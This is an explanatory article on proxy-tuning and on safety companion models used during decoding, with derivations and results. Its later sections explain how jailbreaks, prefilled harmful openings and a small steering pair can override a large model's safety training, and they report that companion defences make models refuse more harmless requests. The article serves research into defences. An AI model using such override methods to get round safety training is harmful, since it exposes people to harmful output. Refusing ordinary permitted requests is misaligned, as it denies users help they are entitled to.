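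$$\max_\pi\; \sum_y \pi(y|x)\,r(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})$$

The number $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away. To find the maximum, define

$$\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Dividing the objective by $\beta$ and collecting terms turns it into

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{tuned}}) + \log Z(x)$$

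Only the first term depends on $\pi$, and it reaches its highest value, zero, when $\pi$ equals $\pi_{\text{tuned}}$. That distribution is therefore the optimum. Taking logarithms of its definition gives

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)} = \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

So the difference between a model's log-probabilities after and before tuning is the reward, in units of $\beta$, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant disappears in renormalisation. Multiplying a large model's probabilities by the small pair's ratio then gives

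$$\pi_{\text{large}}(y|x)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{small, tuned}}(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{small, untuned}}(y|x)} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{large}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

which is exactly what training the large model on the same reward, with the same penalty, would produce. The algebra also gives the steering strength a meaning. Raising the ratio to the power $\alpha$ multiplies the reward by $\alpha$, which has the same effect as dividing the penalty by $\alpha$. A strength of 2 imitates a large model trained with half the penalty.

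Real training rarely reaches the optimum, and developers tune many models on example answers with no explicit reward. Mitchell and colleagues reply that every tuned model is optimal for some reward, namely the log-ratio itself. The algebra then still holds, but the conclusion is weaker, because the small pair's reward reflects whatever the small model learned, including its mistakes, and a large model trained on the same data might not have learned the same thing.

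Rewards can also be added together. Mitchell and colleagues tuned one 7-billion-parameter (7B) Llama-2 model to be helpful and another to be harmless, then combined their log-ratios in varying proportions to set the balance between the two aims at decoding time. The same combinations gave better trade-offs when applied to a 70B base model than to a 7B one.

### From whole outputs to single tokens

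The result above holds for complete outputs. Sampling from that distribution directly would require a sum over every possible text, so in practice the sampler applies the ratio to one token at a time and renormalises at each step. This leaves out a factor. The correct probability of the next token $y_t$ is

$$\pi^*(y_t|x,y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{large}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})\;\rho(y_t|x,y_{<t})\;V(x,y_{\le t})$$

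where $\rho$ is the small pair's ratio for that token and $V$ is the average ratio for the rest of the text, taken over the continuations that the large model would write. If the large model were identical to the untuned small one, $V$ would always be 1, because averaging tuned/untuned over the untuned model's own outputs just adds up the tuned model's probabilities. With a different large model, $V$ varies from token to token, and the token-by-token rule ignores it.

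Suppose an output has an opening, A or B, followed by a good or bad ending. The untuned small model produces each opening and each ending with probability 0.5. Tuning raises its probability of a good ending to 0.9 but doesn't change the probabilities of the openings, because both led to good endings equally often. The large model also produces each opening with probability 0.5, but its probability of a good ending is 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B.

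| | Opens with A | Good ending |
|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Token-by-token steering | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Exact whole-output steering | 0.82 | 0.90 |

The token-by-token rule improves the endings but doesn't steer the large model away from B, because B was never a problem for the small model. The approximation is therefore good when the two models tend to continue a text similarly.

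Mitchell and colleagues tested the token-level version on three model families, with models of up to 180 billion parameters. Steering a large base model with a small pair closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small tuned model and the large tuned one. Steering a small base model with a large pair did more for helpfulness. They concluded that factual knowledge comes mostly from the scale of pretraining and helpfulness from the scale of tuning. GPT-4 scored the answers. On a sample of 100, it agreed with human raters only 61% of the time about whether an answer contained a factual error, but when the researchers checked disagreements themselves, they usually sided with GPT-4.

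### Results on Llama-2

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) named the method in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* and tested it on standard benchmarks. They steered the 13B and 70B base versions of Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta, with a steering strength of 1. The expert was the 7B chat version, which Meta had trained to follow instructions and behave safely, and the anti-expert was the 7B base version. Running two 7B models beside a 70B one adds about 20% to the computation per token.

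| Test (all in %) | 70B base | 7B chat alone | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions, win rate | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| School arithmetic, correct | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| Toxic continuations | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Misleading questions, multiple choice, correct | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| Misleading questions, open answers, true and informative | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

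On average, proxy-tuning closed 88.1% of the gap between the 70B base model and its chat version, and 91.1% of the gap at 13B. But by the same calculation, the 7B chat model alone closes about 76% of the gap at 70B, because the untuned base model barely answers instructions. The large model's contribution is the difference between the second and third columns, which is 9 points in arithmetic and 3 to 6 points on the other tests except toxicity, where the small model already scored zero. In arithmetic, proxy-tuning closed only about half the gap.

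On the open-ended misleading questions, the proxy-tuned 70B model gave true answers 92.3% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the 70B chat model. It was only one point less informative. Liu and colleagues suggest that steering preserves knowledge that direct tuning damages. But the 7B chat model also beat the 70B chat model on the combined score, so part of the advantage may come from how Meta tuned the smaller model.

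The pair mainly changed how the large model answered. In the 13B experiments, the tokens whose probability rose most included "There", as in "There is no scientific", and "provide", as in "I cannot provide". In arithmetic solutions, steering raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 on the left side of an equals sign, where the model sets up the calculation, and 0.056 on the right, where only one answer is correct.

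Proxy-tuning can also make very unlikely tokens the most likely ones. When the expert had learned to write four hash marks before each final answer, more than 99.7% of the steered models' solutions used that format, although the base models had not been trained on it. The method works the same way whether the expert is helpful or harmful, so a harmful pair can override a large model's safety training.

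Liu and colleagues then tried proxy-tuning on GPT-3.5, a private OpenAI model whose interface revealed only the five most likely tokens. They asked it multiple-choice questions about news after its training data ended, so that only the tokens A to D mattered. For the expert, they trained a 7B model on articles retrieved for those questions. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%, even though the expert alone scored only 37.2%. The interface couldn't continue a partly written answer, so the experiment gives little evidence about steering longer texts from a private model.

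### Later versions

*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026; first released in June 2025) describes a way to steer a model from one family with a pair from another by combining their predictions byte by byte. The researchers steered Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with a 1B pair from the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 family. On school arithmetic, the steered model scored 76.6%, compared with 55.3% for the Llama base model and 51.9% for the small expert. On a broad test of academic knowledge, it scored 59.5%, compared with 27.8% for the base model and 35.2% for the expert. Its win rate on open-ended instructions was 33.5%, up from 0.9% for the base model but no higher than the expert's.

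In ordinary proxy-tuning, the small model learns to correct its own errors, which may not be the large model's errors. Another line of work adds the large model's logits during training as well, so that the small model learns only what the combination still lacks. This normally requires querying the large model for every training example. *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2025) replaces most of those queries with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the large model's logits from a few examples and estimates its own uncertainty. The large model is queried only for those examples and for the cases where the Gaussian process is most uncertain.

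On eleven classification and question-answering datasets, a 7B pair steering Llama-2-13B reached an average accuracy of 84.9% with ordinary proxy-tuning and 86.9% with the new method, which used 1.38% of the usual queries. Ordinary proxy-tuning failed with the newer Qwen3 models, lowering the 14B model's accuracy from 84.9% to 84.0%, while the 8B model alone scored 90.8% after full fine-tuning. Training the expert for the combination raised the 14B model's accuracy to 92.1%.

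Proxy-tuning can also suppress knowledge. For the financial forecasts described earlier, Merchant and Levy tested whether a pair of 4B models could suppress what Google's Gemma 3 27B had learned about company mergers. They chose mergers that the 27B model had learned about and the 4B model mostly hadn't, because training the small model on new facts changes its logits more. When prompted to suggest acquisitions, the steered model output the real takeover targets significantly less often. At a strength of 2, its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 77.9% to 77.6%. However, the knowledge remains in the large model's parameters, so anyone who runs that model without the pair can still access it.

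### Choosing the steering strength

A strength of 1 is justified in theory because it imitates training with the same penalty, and it often works without adjustment. Higher values usually strengthen the intended effect but make something else worse. In the DExperts experiments, toxicity fell and perplexity rose smoothly as α increased, and Liu and colleagues chose 2 as a compromise. To control sentiment, they used 3.2, because above that value each further gain came with a larger loss of fluency.

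Liu and colleagues varied α from 0.2 to 2 with Llama-2 on the misleading questions. Truthfulness kept rising with α, but informativeness peaked at 0.4, probably because stronger steering made the model decline to answer more often. The best setting therefore depends on how a developer weighs evasive answers against false ones.

The steering strength doesn't always need careful tuning. In *ProxyThinker*, Xiao, Koo and colleagues (2025) steered models that answer questions about images, and they report substantial gains in their main tests with the strength fixed at 0.5.

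Strengths can't be compared across pairs, because the gap between the two models' logits varies from pair to pair. In one set of tests, Merchant and Levy searched strengths from 0.5 to 1.5 for pairs of 1.3B models, but from 5 to 30 for pairs of trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it.

Nor does α always multiply the same quantity. Xie and colleagues recommend values between 0.6 and 1.4 and report that accuracy falls when α is very large, but their formula is

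$$\ell(x) = \ell_{\text{small, tuned}}(x) + \alpha\,\big[\ell_{\text{large}}(x) - \ell_{\text{small, untuned}}(x)\big]$$

At $\alpha = 1$, this formula matches ordinary proxy-tuning. Values above 1 give the large model extra weight, so setting $\alpha$ too high means relying too much on that model and passing on its errors, whereas in the usual formula it means relying too much on the small pair. In tests on two datasets, accuracy was generally highest when $\alpha$ had about the same value in training and in use.

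### When the transfer works

The small pair's change has to resemble the change that direct tuning would make in the large model. This can be stated exactly. Let $T$ be the next-token distribution of the large model after direct tuning, and $Q$ the proxy-tuned one. For each token, let $D$ be the change in log-probability that the pair supplies, including the factor α, minus the change that direct tuning would make. Then $Q$ is proportional to $T e^{D}$, and its divergence from $T$ is

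$$\mathrm{KL}(T\,\|\,Q) = \log \mathbb{E}_T\big[e^{D}\big] - \mathbb{E}_T[D]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_T$ is the average over tokens drawn from $T$. The divergence is zero when $D$ is the same for every token. For small mismatches it is about half the variance of $D$. Because of the exponential, a single token that the pair promotes far too strongly can spoil the result, which is how disagreements over answer formats cause trouble.

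Reasoning training seems to transfer well because it changes relatively few tokens. *RAST* (Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studied Qwen-2.5 models trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions to mathematics problems. Given the trained 32B model's solutions one token at a time, the untuned version ranked the actual next token first about 95% of the time. Many of the exceptions were tokens that begin a check or a change of approach.

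They then steered the untuned 32B model with pairs of different sizes. On a set of 500 competition-style problems, a 14B pair recovered 95% of the gain from training the 32B model directly, a 7B pair 82%, and a 1.5B pair 40%. The smallest pair was also at a disadvantage because it had been trained with a different prompt format. The 7B pair recovered more of the gain in a 14B model (94%) than in the 32B one, which suggests that a larger size gap makes transfer harder.

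An expert's own score is a poor guide to how well it will steer a larger model. Xiao and colleagues trained two 2B experts on the same spatial reasoning data, one by imitating example answers and one by reinforcement learning. The imitation-trained expert scored higher by itself, 61.0% against 58.4%. But when used to steer a 7B model that scored 62.7%, it lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, while the other expert raised it by 3.6. The researchers attribute this to reinforcement learning strengthening habits, such as checking one's work, that a larger model can also use. The gains were uneven, however. One 7B expert raised a 32B model's score on visual mathematics problems from 38.4% to 40.8%, but lowered a 72B model's from 38.1% to 36.2%. On a test that relies heavily on factual knowledge, none of the experts produced a clear improvement.

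Specialised knowledge is difficult to transfer for a related reason. Liu and colleagues used a 7B model trained extensively on code to steer Llama-2-70B. On one programming benchmark the combination solved 70.7% of the problems, compared with 68.9% for the 7B model alone and 89.2% for a 70B model with the same code training. On a second benchmark the combination scored 50.6%, below the 7B model's 53.6%. The large model had learned more from general text than the small one, but this helped little with programming, and the pair could supply only what a 7B model had learned about code.

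## Safety-trained companion models during decoding

A chat model's safety training often fails. Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals, can draw out harmful answers, and further training on specialist data can weaken the refusals. One defence is to run a second model with extra safety training beside the main one during decoding. This companion shifts the main model's token probabilities toward a refusal. The arithmetic is close to that of proxy-tuning, but the aim is narrower, because the companion should take over when a request is harmful and have almost no effect otherwise. Most of the design work goes into distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

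### SafeDecoding

*SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) is based on the observation that even when a jailbreak makes "Sure" the most likely first word, words that open a refusal, such as "Sorry" and "As", are still among the top candidates. A defence therefore only has to make those words more likely.

The companion is a copy of the main model, fine-tuned on the main model's own answers to 36 harmful requests. The training set included only the answers that GPT-4 judged to be real refusals.

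At each step, the method first chooses the candidate tokens. It ranks each model's tokens by probability and finds the smallest $k$ for which the two top-$k$ lists share at least five tokens. Only the shared tokens stay in play, so a token that either model ranks low drops out. The method then scores each candidate:

$$P(x) = p_{\text{main}}(x) + \alpha\,\big[p_{\text{companion}}(x) - p_{\text{main}}(x)\big]$$

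This has the same form as the steering formula but adds probabilities instead of logits. The mixture weights are $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, and Xu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 3, which gives −2 and 3. Two probabilities differ by at most 1, so a token with near-zero probability under one model can't receive the very large boost that logit steering can give it.

A strength of 3 still gives the companion a lot of influence. If a token that begins to comply leads one that begins to refuse by $g$ in the main model's probabilities and by $g'$ in the companion's, its lead in the combined score is $3g' - 2g$. The refusing token therefore scores higher whenever $g'$ is less than two thirds of $g$. Suppose the main model gives the complying and refusing tokens probabilities of 0.80 and 0.10, and the companion gives them 0.65 and 0.25. Both models favor complying, but the combined scores are 0.35 and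 0.55, so the system refuses. This is why a lightly trained companion is enough, and also why a companion only slightly more cautious than the main model can cause refusals of harmless questions.

SafeDecoding combines the models only for the first two tokens, and the main model writes the rest alone. Xu and colleagues reasoned that steering the whole answer would make the model slower and too conservative. It also seemed unnecessary, because earlier research had found that a jailbreak mostly depends on getting the model to open its answer with agreement.

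They tested the method on six sets of jailbreak prompts and counted an attack as successful if the response contained no standard refusal phrase. For Vicuna-7B, a chat model with weak safety training, success rates fell from 40–100% to 0–9%. For Llama-2-7B-chat, the highest rate fell from 32% to 4%. Scores out of 10 for following ordinary instructions fell from 6.70 to 6.63 for Vicuna and from 6.38 to 6.07 for Llama-2. Time per token rose by 7% for Vicuna and 3% for Llama-2.

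Counting refusal phrases can overstate this method's safety, because a response that first refuses and then complies is counted as safe. Xu and colleagues found 31 such responses out of 250. However, they also had GPT-4 rate the harm in each response from 1 to 5. Vicuna's average ratings on the jailbreak sets fell from 3.6–4.9 to 1.1–1.4, so most of the improvement was real.

*SAFEINFER* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2024) reports similar results for plain harmful questions. On six collections of such questions, SafeDecoding reduced Llama-2-7B-chat's harmful-response rates from 12.5–49.1% to 2.8–9.1%. The paper's own method instead subtracts the predictions of a companion trained to give harmful answers, and it also adjusts the main model's internal activations. It reduced the rates to 1.1–6.1%.

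Absolute harmful-response rates are hard to compare across papers, so the change within a single paper is more informative. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, Banerjee and colleagues measured a rate of 49% for the undefended Llama-2 model, while Xu and colleagues measured 2%.

### Why the first tokens matter

SafeDecoding can stop after two tokens because safety training changes a model's predictions most in the first few tokens of a harmful answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared chat versions of Llama-2 and Google's Gemma with the base versions, which had no safety training. They fed both versions the same harmful answers and measured the KL divergence between their predictions at each token. The divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones, so once a harmful answer is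 under way, the chat model continues it much as the base model would.

The opening of an answer also strongly affects models without safety training. When Qi and colleagues made the base models begin every answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the harmful-response rate on HEx-PHI fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. The base models had already learned from ordinary text that a refusal isn't usually followed by the content that was refused.

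This gives training an easy shortcut. Let $h$ be a harmful answer to a prompt $x$, with first token $h_1$ and remaining tokens $h_{>1}$. Then

$$p(h|x) = p(h_1|x)\;p(h_{>1}|x, h_1)$$

Training can make a harmful response very unlikely by reducing only the probability of a harmful opening. The probability of continuing harmfully after such an opening then stays high, and the usual training methods don't reduce it. People who write example answers don't start with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful openings that would be penalized.

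Qi and colleagues tested the second factor by placing the start of a harmful answer in the model's output and letting the model continue. Llama-2-7B-chat gave harmful responses 42.1% of the time after five such tokens and 57.0% after forty. They then trained it on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off after up to 100 tokens and turns into a refusal. This training reduced the rates to 2.8% and 4.5%, but also lowered the model's win rate on ordinary instructions from 51.8% to 49.5%. Qi and colleagues call the usual result of safety training shallow safety alignment and the improved result deep safety alignment.

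This finding implies that a companion model can often keep an answer safe by steering only its first few tokens, which takes little compute. However, this does not correct an answer that becomes unsafe later.

### Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding

Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) showed this gap in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*. When they placed ten tokens of a harmful answer in Llama-2-7B-chat's output, it gave harmful responses 33.0% of the time without a defence and 33.9% with SafeDecoding. They wanted to give large models deep safety alignment by training only a small one. As the companion, they trained the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama on examples like those of Qi and colleagues.

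A companion this small writes much worse than the main model, yet it has to keep steering well past the opening of the answer. No fixed strength worked in SafeDecoding's formula, because high strengths ruined the main model's arithmetic and low ones didn't stop the harmful answers. The system therefore switches between two ways of combining the models, and it decides when to switch using a technique that developers use to speed up generation.

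In speculative sampling, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once, which takes much less time than writing them one by one. Here it works as follows:

1. The companion drafts three tokens.
2. The main model reads the draft in a single pass and gives its own distribution at each position.
3. The system combines the two distributions at each position and picks a token. If the token matches the draft, the system moves on to the next one. At the first mismatch it keeps its own choice, discards the rest of the draft and asks for a new one.
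4. After every seven tokens, the system calculates the match ratio, which is the share of those tokens that came unchanged from the draft.

On an ordinary question, both models give helpful answers, so the main model accepts many of the tokens the companion drafts. On a jailbreak, the companion drafts a refusal while the main model complies, so the match ratio drops. When the ratio falls below a threshold, initially 0.6, the system switches from the Intersection scheme to the Union scheme.

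Both schemes use SafeDecoding's scoring formula. Under Intersection, the candidates are tokens that both models rank highly, or the main model's own top ten if its highest-ranked tokens are missing from the shared list. The strength for the Llama-2 models is 0.3. Under Union, the candidates are the top ten tokens of either model, so a refusal stays available even if the main model ranks it low, and the strength is 0.8. Suppose the main model gives a complying token a probability of 0.90 and a refusing token 0.05, and the companion swaps these probabilities. Under Intersection, the scores are about 0.65 and 0.31, so the answer continues. Under Union, they are 0.22 and 0.73, so the system refuses.

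The system always starts with Intersection, so a harmful answer can run for seven tokens before the first switch. This delay is tolerable only because the companion has been trained to refuse partway through an answer. Once the combination follows the companion, more of the drafts are accepted and the system can switch back. By then the text contains a refusal, which the main model will tend to continue.

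The table gives results for responses prefilled with 20 tokens of a harmful answer. "Retrained" means that Wang, Zhu and Cheng trained the main model itself on the deep-alignment examples. The companion for Llama-3.1 was a 1-billion-parameter Meta model.

| Main model | Harmful, no defence (%) | Harmful, with companion (%) | Harmful, retrained (%) | Arithmetic score, before → with companion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
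| Llama-2-7B-chat | 34.2 | 5.8 | 4.5 | 15.9 → 13.7 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 32.4 | 5.5 | not tested | 32.3 → 26.5 |
| Vicuna-7B | 68.8 | 10.3 | 26.7 | 24.6 → 22.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.8 | 5.9 | 1.5 | 81.8 → 75.2 |

The companion made models nearly as safe as retraining on safety did, with less damage to their other abilities. Retraining cut Llama-3.1's arithmetic score to 10.3. The companion also added few needless refusals. On XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, a judge model found that Llama-2-7B-chat wrongly refused 20.0% of the time without a defence, 20.8% with the companion and 28.4% with SafeDecoding.

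The results were less favorable on jailbreak prompts. Across three sets of them, the method reduced attack success rates for Vicuna from 58–86% to 8–18%, while SafeDecoding reduced them to 0–4%. Wang, Zhu and Cheng suspect this is because TinyLlama's conversational style differs too much from Vicuna's. They tested no main model larger than 13 billion parameters.

Drafting also saved more time than the extra model added, so time per token was 8% to 29% lower than for the undefended models. But the undefended models ran without a drafting model, which would have sped them up too.

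### SecDecoding

A small companion's distribution reflects its caution, but also its weak writing and poor arithmetic. *SecDecoding* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) removes most of these weaknesses by returning to a steering pair, as in proxy-tuning. The expert is a small model fine-tuned to refuse, and the anti-expert is the same model before that training. The researchers also trained the expert on the small model's own answers to harmless questions, so that the pair would agree on ordinary questions.

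The steering strength changes with every token. At position $t$ it is

$$\alpha_t = 10\,\big(1 - e^{-10\,d_t}\big)\,e^{-0.05\,(t-1)}$$

Here $d_t$ is the sum of the absolute differences between the pair's probabilities for a fixed list of tokens typical of refusals, along with a few typical of agreement. Tokens that both models give a very low probability are left out. When the pair's probabilities match, $d_t$ is zero and the main model's output is unchanged. At the first token, a $d_t$ of 0.01 gives a strength of about 1, and 0.1 gives 6.3. The last factor halves the strength roughly every 14 tokens, so the protection fades, though it lasts longer than SafeDecoding's two tokens.

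These strengths are high. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of a refusal token from 0.01 to 0.11 in the small model and leaves the proportions among all other tokens unchanged. The token's odds rise by a factor of 12. With $d_t = 0.1$, the system raises this factor to the power 6.3, which multiplies the main model's odds of refusing by about seven million, even though the expert itself would comply 89% of the time. *CoGate* (2026), which uses companion models to make generated code more secure, describes this as a blind spot of such signals. The difference between two models shows how much more the expert favors a token than its earlier version did, but not whether the expert is confident at that step.

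Wang, Liu and colleagues used pairs of models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and tested seven kinds of jailbreak. The jailbreaks' average success rate fell from 68% to 1% for Alibaba's Qwen2-7B. The other main models had been deliberately stripped of their safety training. Their averages fell from 88% to 8% for a 72B Qwen2 model, from 63% to 3% for an 8B Llama-3 model, and from 90% to 12% for a 70B Llama-3 model. A separate set of jailbreaks collected from the internet was much harder to stop. The defence reduced their success rates from 85–97% to 28–44%.

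On a broad test of academic knowledge, no model lost more than 1.5 points. The Llama models lost more on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness about common misconceptions, where the 8B model's score fell from 51.9% to 43.2% and the 70B model's from 66.2% to 54.4%. Without drafting, the defence cut the 72B model's speed from 3.7 to 2.5 tokens per second. When the expert also drafted tokens, the speed rose to 5.6.

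In their evaluation, Wang, Liu and colleagues generated only 32 tokens per response and checked them for refusal phrases, so a response that refused and later complied would count as safe. They also didn't measure needless refusals, which are the obvious risk when a slight shift in a pair of small models can produce a near-certain refusal.

A cross-family test used a Llama pair to steer Qwen2 main models. Success rates stayed between 0% and about 14%. In rare cases the two families worded refusals differently, and the steering lowered the probability of both wordings, which let an unsafe token move up in the ranking.

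### AlignBeam

Steering across families matters most for specialist models, because a medical or financial model may have stopped refusing harmful requests and have no safe related model with the same vocabulary. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) designed AlignBeam for this case. All their main tests used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Alibaba, as the companion.

To translate between vocabularies, the system takes the companion's 50 most likely tokens, turns each into text, and looks the text up in the main model's vocabulary. If the text is a single token there, its score is the equal-weight average of the two models' probabilities. If it splits into several tokens, the system drops it, which happens to about 12% of the companion's tokens when the two models come from different families. The system then renormalises the scores. Tokens outside the companion's top 50 get no score,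 so during this stage the companion can exclude any token by ranking it below the top 50, although the formula looks like a mixture.

The three highest-scoring first tokens each start a separate draft. The system extends each draft with combined predictions, usually for six tokens in all, and the main model then finishes the drafts alone. A judge model rates each draft for harm, and the system returns the safest one. The mathematics model needed 20 combined tokens because after six it tended to refuse and then answer anyway.

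Chawla and colleagues tested five main models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. AdvBench consists of direct harmful requests, while WildJailbreak surrounds such requests with several sentences of misleading context. The table gives percentages before and after adding AlignBeam. "Refused" means the response contained a standard refusal phrase, and "judged harmful" means a separate classifier labeled it harmful.

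| Main model | AdvBench, refused | AdvBench, judged harmful | WildJailbreak, refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 17.5 → 94.4 | 47.5 → 1.7 | 13.3 → 19.7 |
| Medical | 40.2 → 91.7 | 40.8 → 1.0 | 14.1 → 16.2 |
| Financial | 29.6 → 94.8 | 21.5 → 1.9 | 42.7 → 33.2 |
| Mathematics | 11.2 → 80.6 | 53.1 → 8.7 | 11.5 → 15.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, base (shared vocabulary) | 91.9 → 95.8 | 4.4 → 0.6 | 16.1 → 20.9 |

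With the four models from other families, refusals on AdvBench rose by 51 to 77 points. Harmful responses fell by only 20 to 46 points, because models without safety training often produce incoherent text, which is neither a refusal nor harmful.

On WildJailbreak, refusals rose by only 2 to 6 points, and fell for the financial model. Chawla and colleagues say the gains were small because the models are combined for only a short stretch of tokens, and the harmful content comes after it. They attribute the financial model's result to refusals in unusual wording, but the classifier's safety score for that model also fell, from 43.2% to 41.4%. Adding AlignBeam to models that already had good safety training made them less safe on this test, evidently because a weak companion can override a safer main model. The classifier's score fell from 62.2% to 52.0% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and from 81.4%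 to 62.9% for a version of it fine-tuned on financial advice.

The combined model also picks up the companion's tendency to refuse harmless requests. With Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal rate on such requests rose from 10% to 26% on one test and from 11.0% to 22.3% on another. Changing the mixing weight hardly affected the rate on the second test. The choice of companion mattered more. In a separate test with a Qwen2.5-7B base model, the combined model refused 62.8% of harmless requests with a 0.5-billion-parameter companion and 41.1% with a 7-billion-parameter one.

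It is less clear how much the companion's safety training contributes. When Chawla and colleagues replaced the companion with its base version, Llama-3.1-8B still refused 69.4% of AdvBench requests. They attribute this to the search over several drafts, but with that search the model refused just 30.4% when the companion influenced only the first token. The base companion probably accounts for much of the difference, since Qwen base models can refuse many requests on their own, as the last row of the table shows.

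A much simpler defence did nearly as well as AlignBeam. When forced to start every answer with a fixed refusal sentence, Llama-3.1-8B refused 97.7% of AdvBench requests and 29% of harmless ones, against 94.4% and 26% with AlignBeam. This defence took 2.4 to 3.2 times as long as undefended generation, while AlignBeam took 4.6 to 6.6 times as long. A faster version of AlignBeam with a single draft takes about twice as long as undefended generation and keeps roughly 80% of the safety gain.

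Task accuracy fell by only 0.4 points in both mathematics and medicine, but Chawla and colleagues measured this with a single draft, no judge and a more permissive prompt for the companion. The full safety configuration may reduce accuracy more. All their prompts were single messages of at most 200 tokens, and they didn't test attacks designed against AlignBeam. An attacker who knows that the companion stops after six tokens could target the output that follows, and the WildJailbreak results suggest that even prompts written without that knowledge often succeed.

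## When a small model overrides a large one

Proxy-tuning takes the logit difference between a small tuned model and its untuned version and adds it to the logits of a large model. The large model's top token usually stays the same, but it can change. Whether it does depends on the three models' probabilities and the steering strength, and the calculation doesn't use the models' parameter counts.

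### The override condition

Let $a$ be the token that the large model prefers and $b$ an alternative. The large model's margin is the logarithm of its odds for $a$ over $b$:

$$m = \log\frac{p_{\text{large}}(a)}{p_{\text{large}}(b)}$$

The pair's log-odds difference measures how much more the expert favors $b$ than the anti-expert does:

$$d = \log\frac{p_{\text{expert}}(b)}{p_{\text{expert}}(a)} - \log\frac{p_{\text{anti}}(b)}{p_{\text{anti}}(a)}$$

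Steering adds $\alpha d$ to the log-odds of $b$, which start at $-m$. So $b$ overtakes $a$ exactly when

$$\alpha d > m$$

Suppose a large model must choose between two single-token spellings, "color" and "colour", and gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.04, a log-odds margin of 3.17. The expert, a small model tuned on British text, gives them 0.30 and 0.60. The anti-expert, the same small model before tuning, gives them 0.90 and 0.05. At a strength of 1, the difference between expert and anti-expert shifts the log-odds toward "colour" by $\log(0.60/0.30) + \log(0.90/0.05)$, or 0.69 + 2.89 = 3.58. This is more than the large model's margin, so "colour" now leads by odds of about 1.5 to 1.

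The flip happens at a strength of about 0.88, but the pair affects the output well below that because a sampler draws tokens at random. The table treats all the other tokens as a single token.

| Steering strength α | "color" | "colour" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

Most of the shift toward "colour" comes from subtracting the anti-expert. The expert prefers "colour" by only 2 to 1, which accounts for 0.69 of the 3.58, and the anti-expert's strong preference for the other spelling supplies the rest. Without an anti-expert, the same small model would need most of the weight to put "colour" ahead, about 75% in a mixture with the large model and about 82% in a product with weights that sum to one.

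The combination can rank a token first even when none of the models does. If the expert gave "color" a probability of 0.50 and "colour" 0.45, all three models would rank "color" first. The pair's difference would still be 2.79, and at a strength of 1.2 the combination would rank "colour" first.

### Where the pull is strong and where it fades

At a strength of 2.8, the pair from the example would reverse even a margin of 10, or odds of about 22,000 to 1. No margin is safe in principle, because a log-ratio grows without limit as the probability in its denominator approaches zero. If the anti-expert's probability for "colour" fell from 0.05 to 0.0005, the pair's difference would rise by 4.6, even though the expert hadn't changed and the anti-expert already considered "colour" unlikely.

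Text quality suffers as α rises, which limits the strength in practice. A developer can also restrict the candidates. Under the 90% cutoff from DExperts, "color" would be the only candidate here, so "colour" could not be selected at any strength. This restriction protects a system only if the person running it chooses to use it.

The small pair has no pull on the large model where the expert and anti-expert agree, and little where they nearly agree. If the expert gives two candidate tokens probabilities of 0.80 and 0.10 and the anti-expert gives them 0.78 and 0.11, the odds in the large model shift by about 13%, which rarely changes the output. On most tokens, the large model writes much as it would alone, with its own knowledge and fluency. This makes proxy-tuning useful, but it also makes overrides a concern, because the small pair determines a few choices and the large model competently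 writes the rest.

An early override can also make later ones unnecessary. Once "colour" is in the text, the large model itself is more likely to write "favour" later, so the pair has a smaller margin to overcome.

### From spelling to refusals

A model refuses by choosing some tokens over others. Safety training makes a large model harder to override only by widening the margin by which it prefers the refusal tokens. In many models that margin is large for the first tokens of an answer and much smaller after them. *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* showed that, in practice, small models could override the safety training of much larger open-weight models from 2023–24. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Emulated Disalignment*, found that releasing a model both with and without safety training created a risk in itself.

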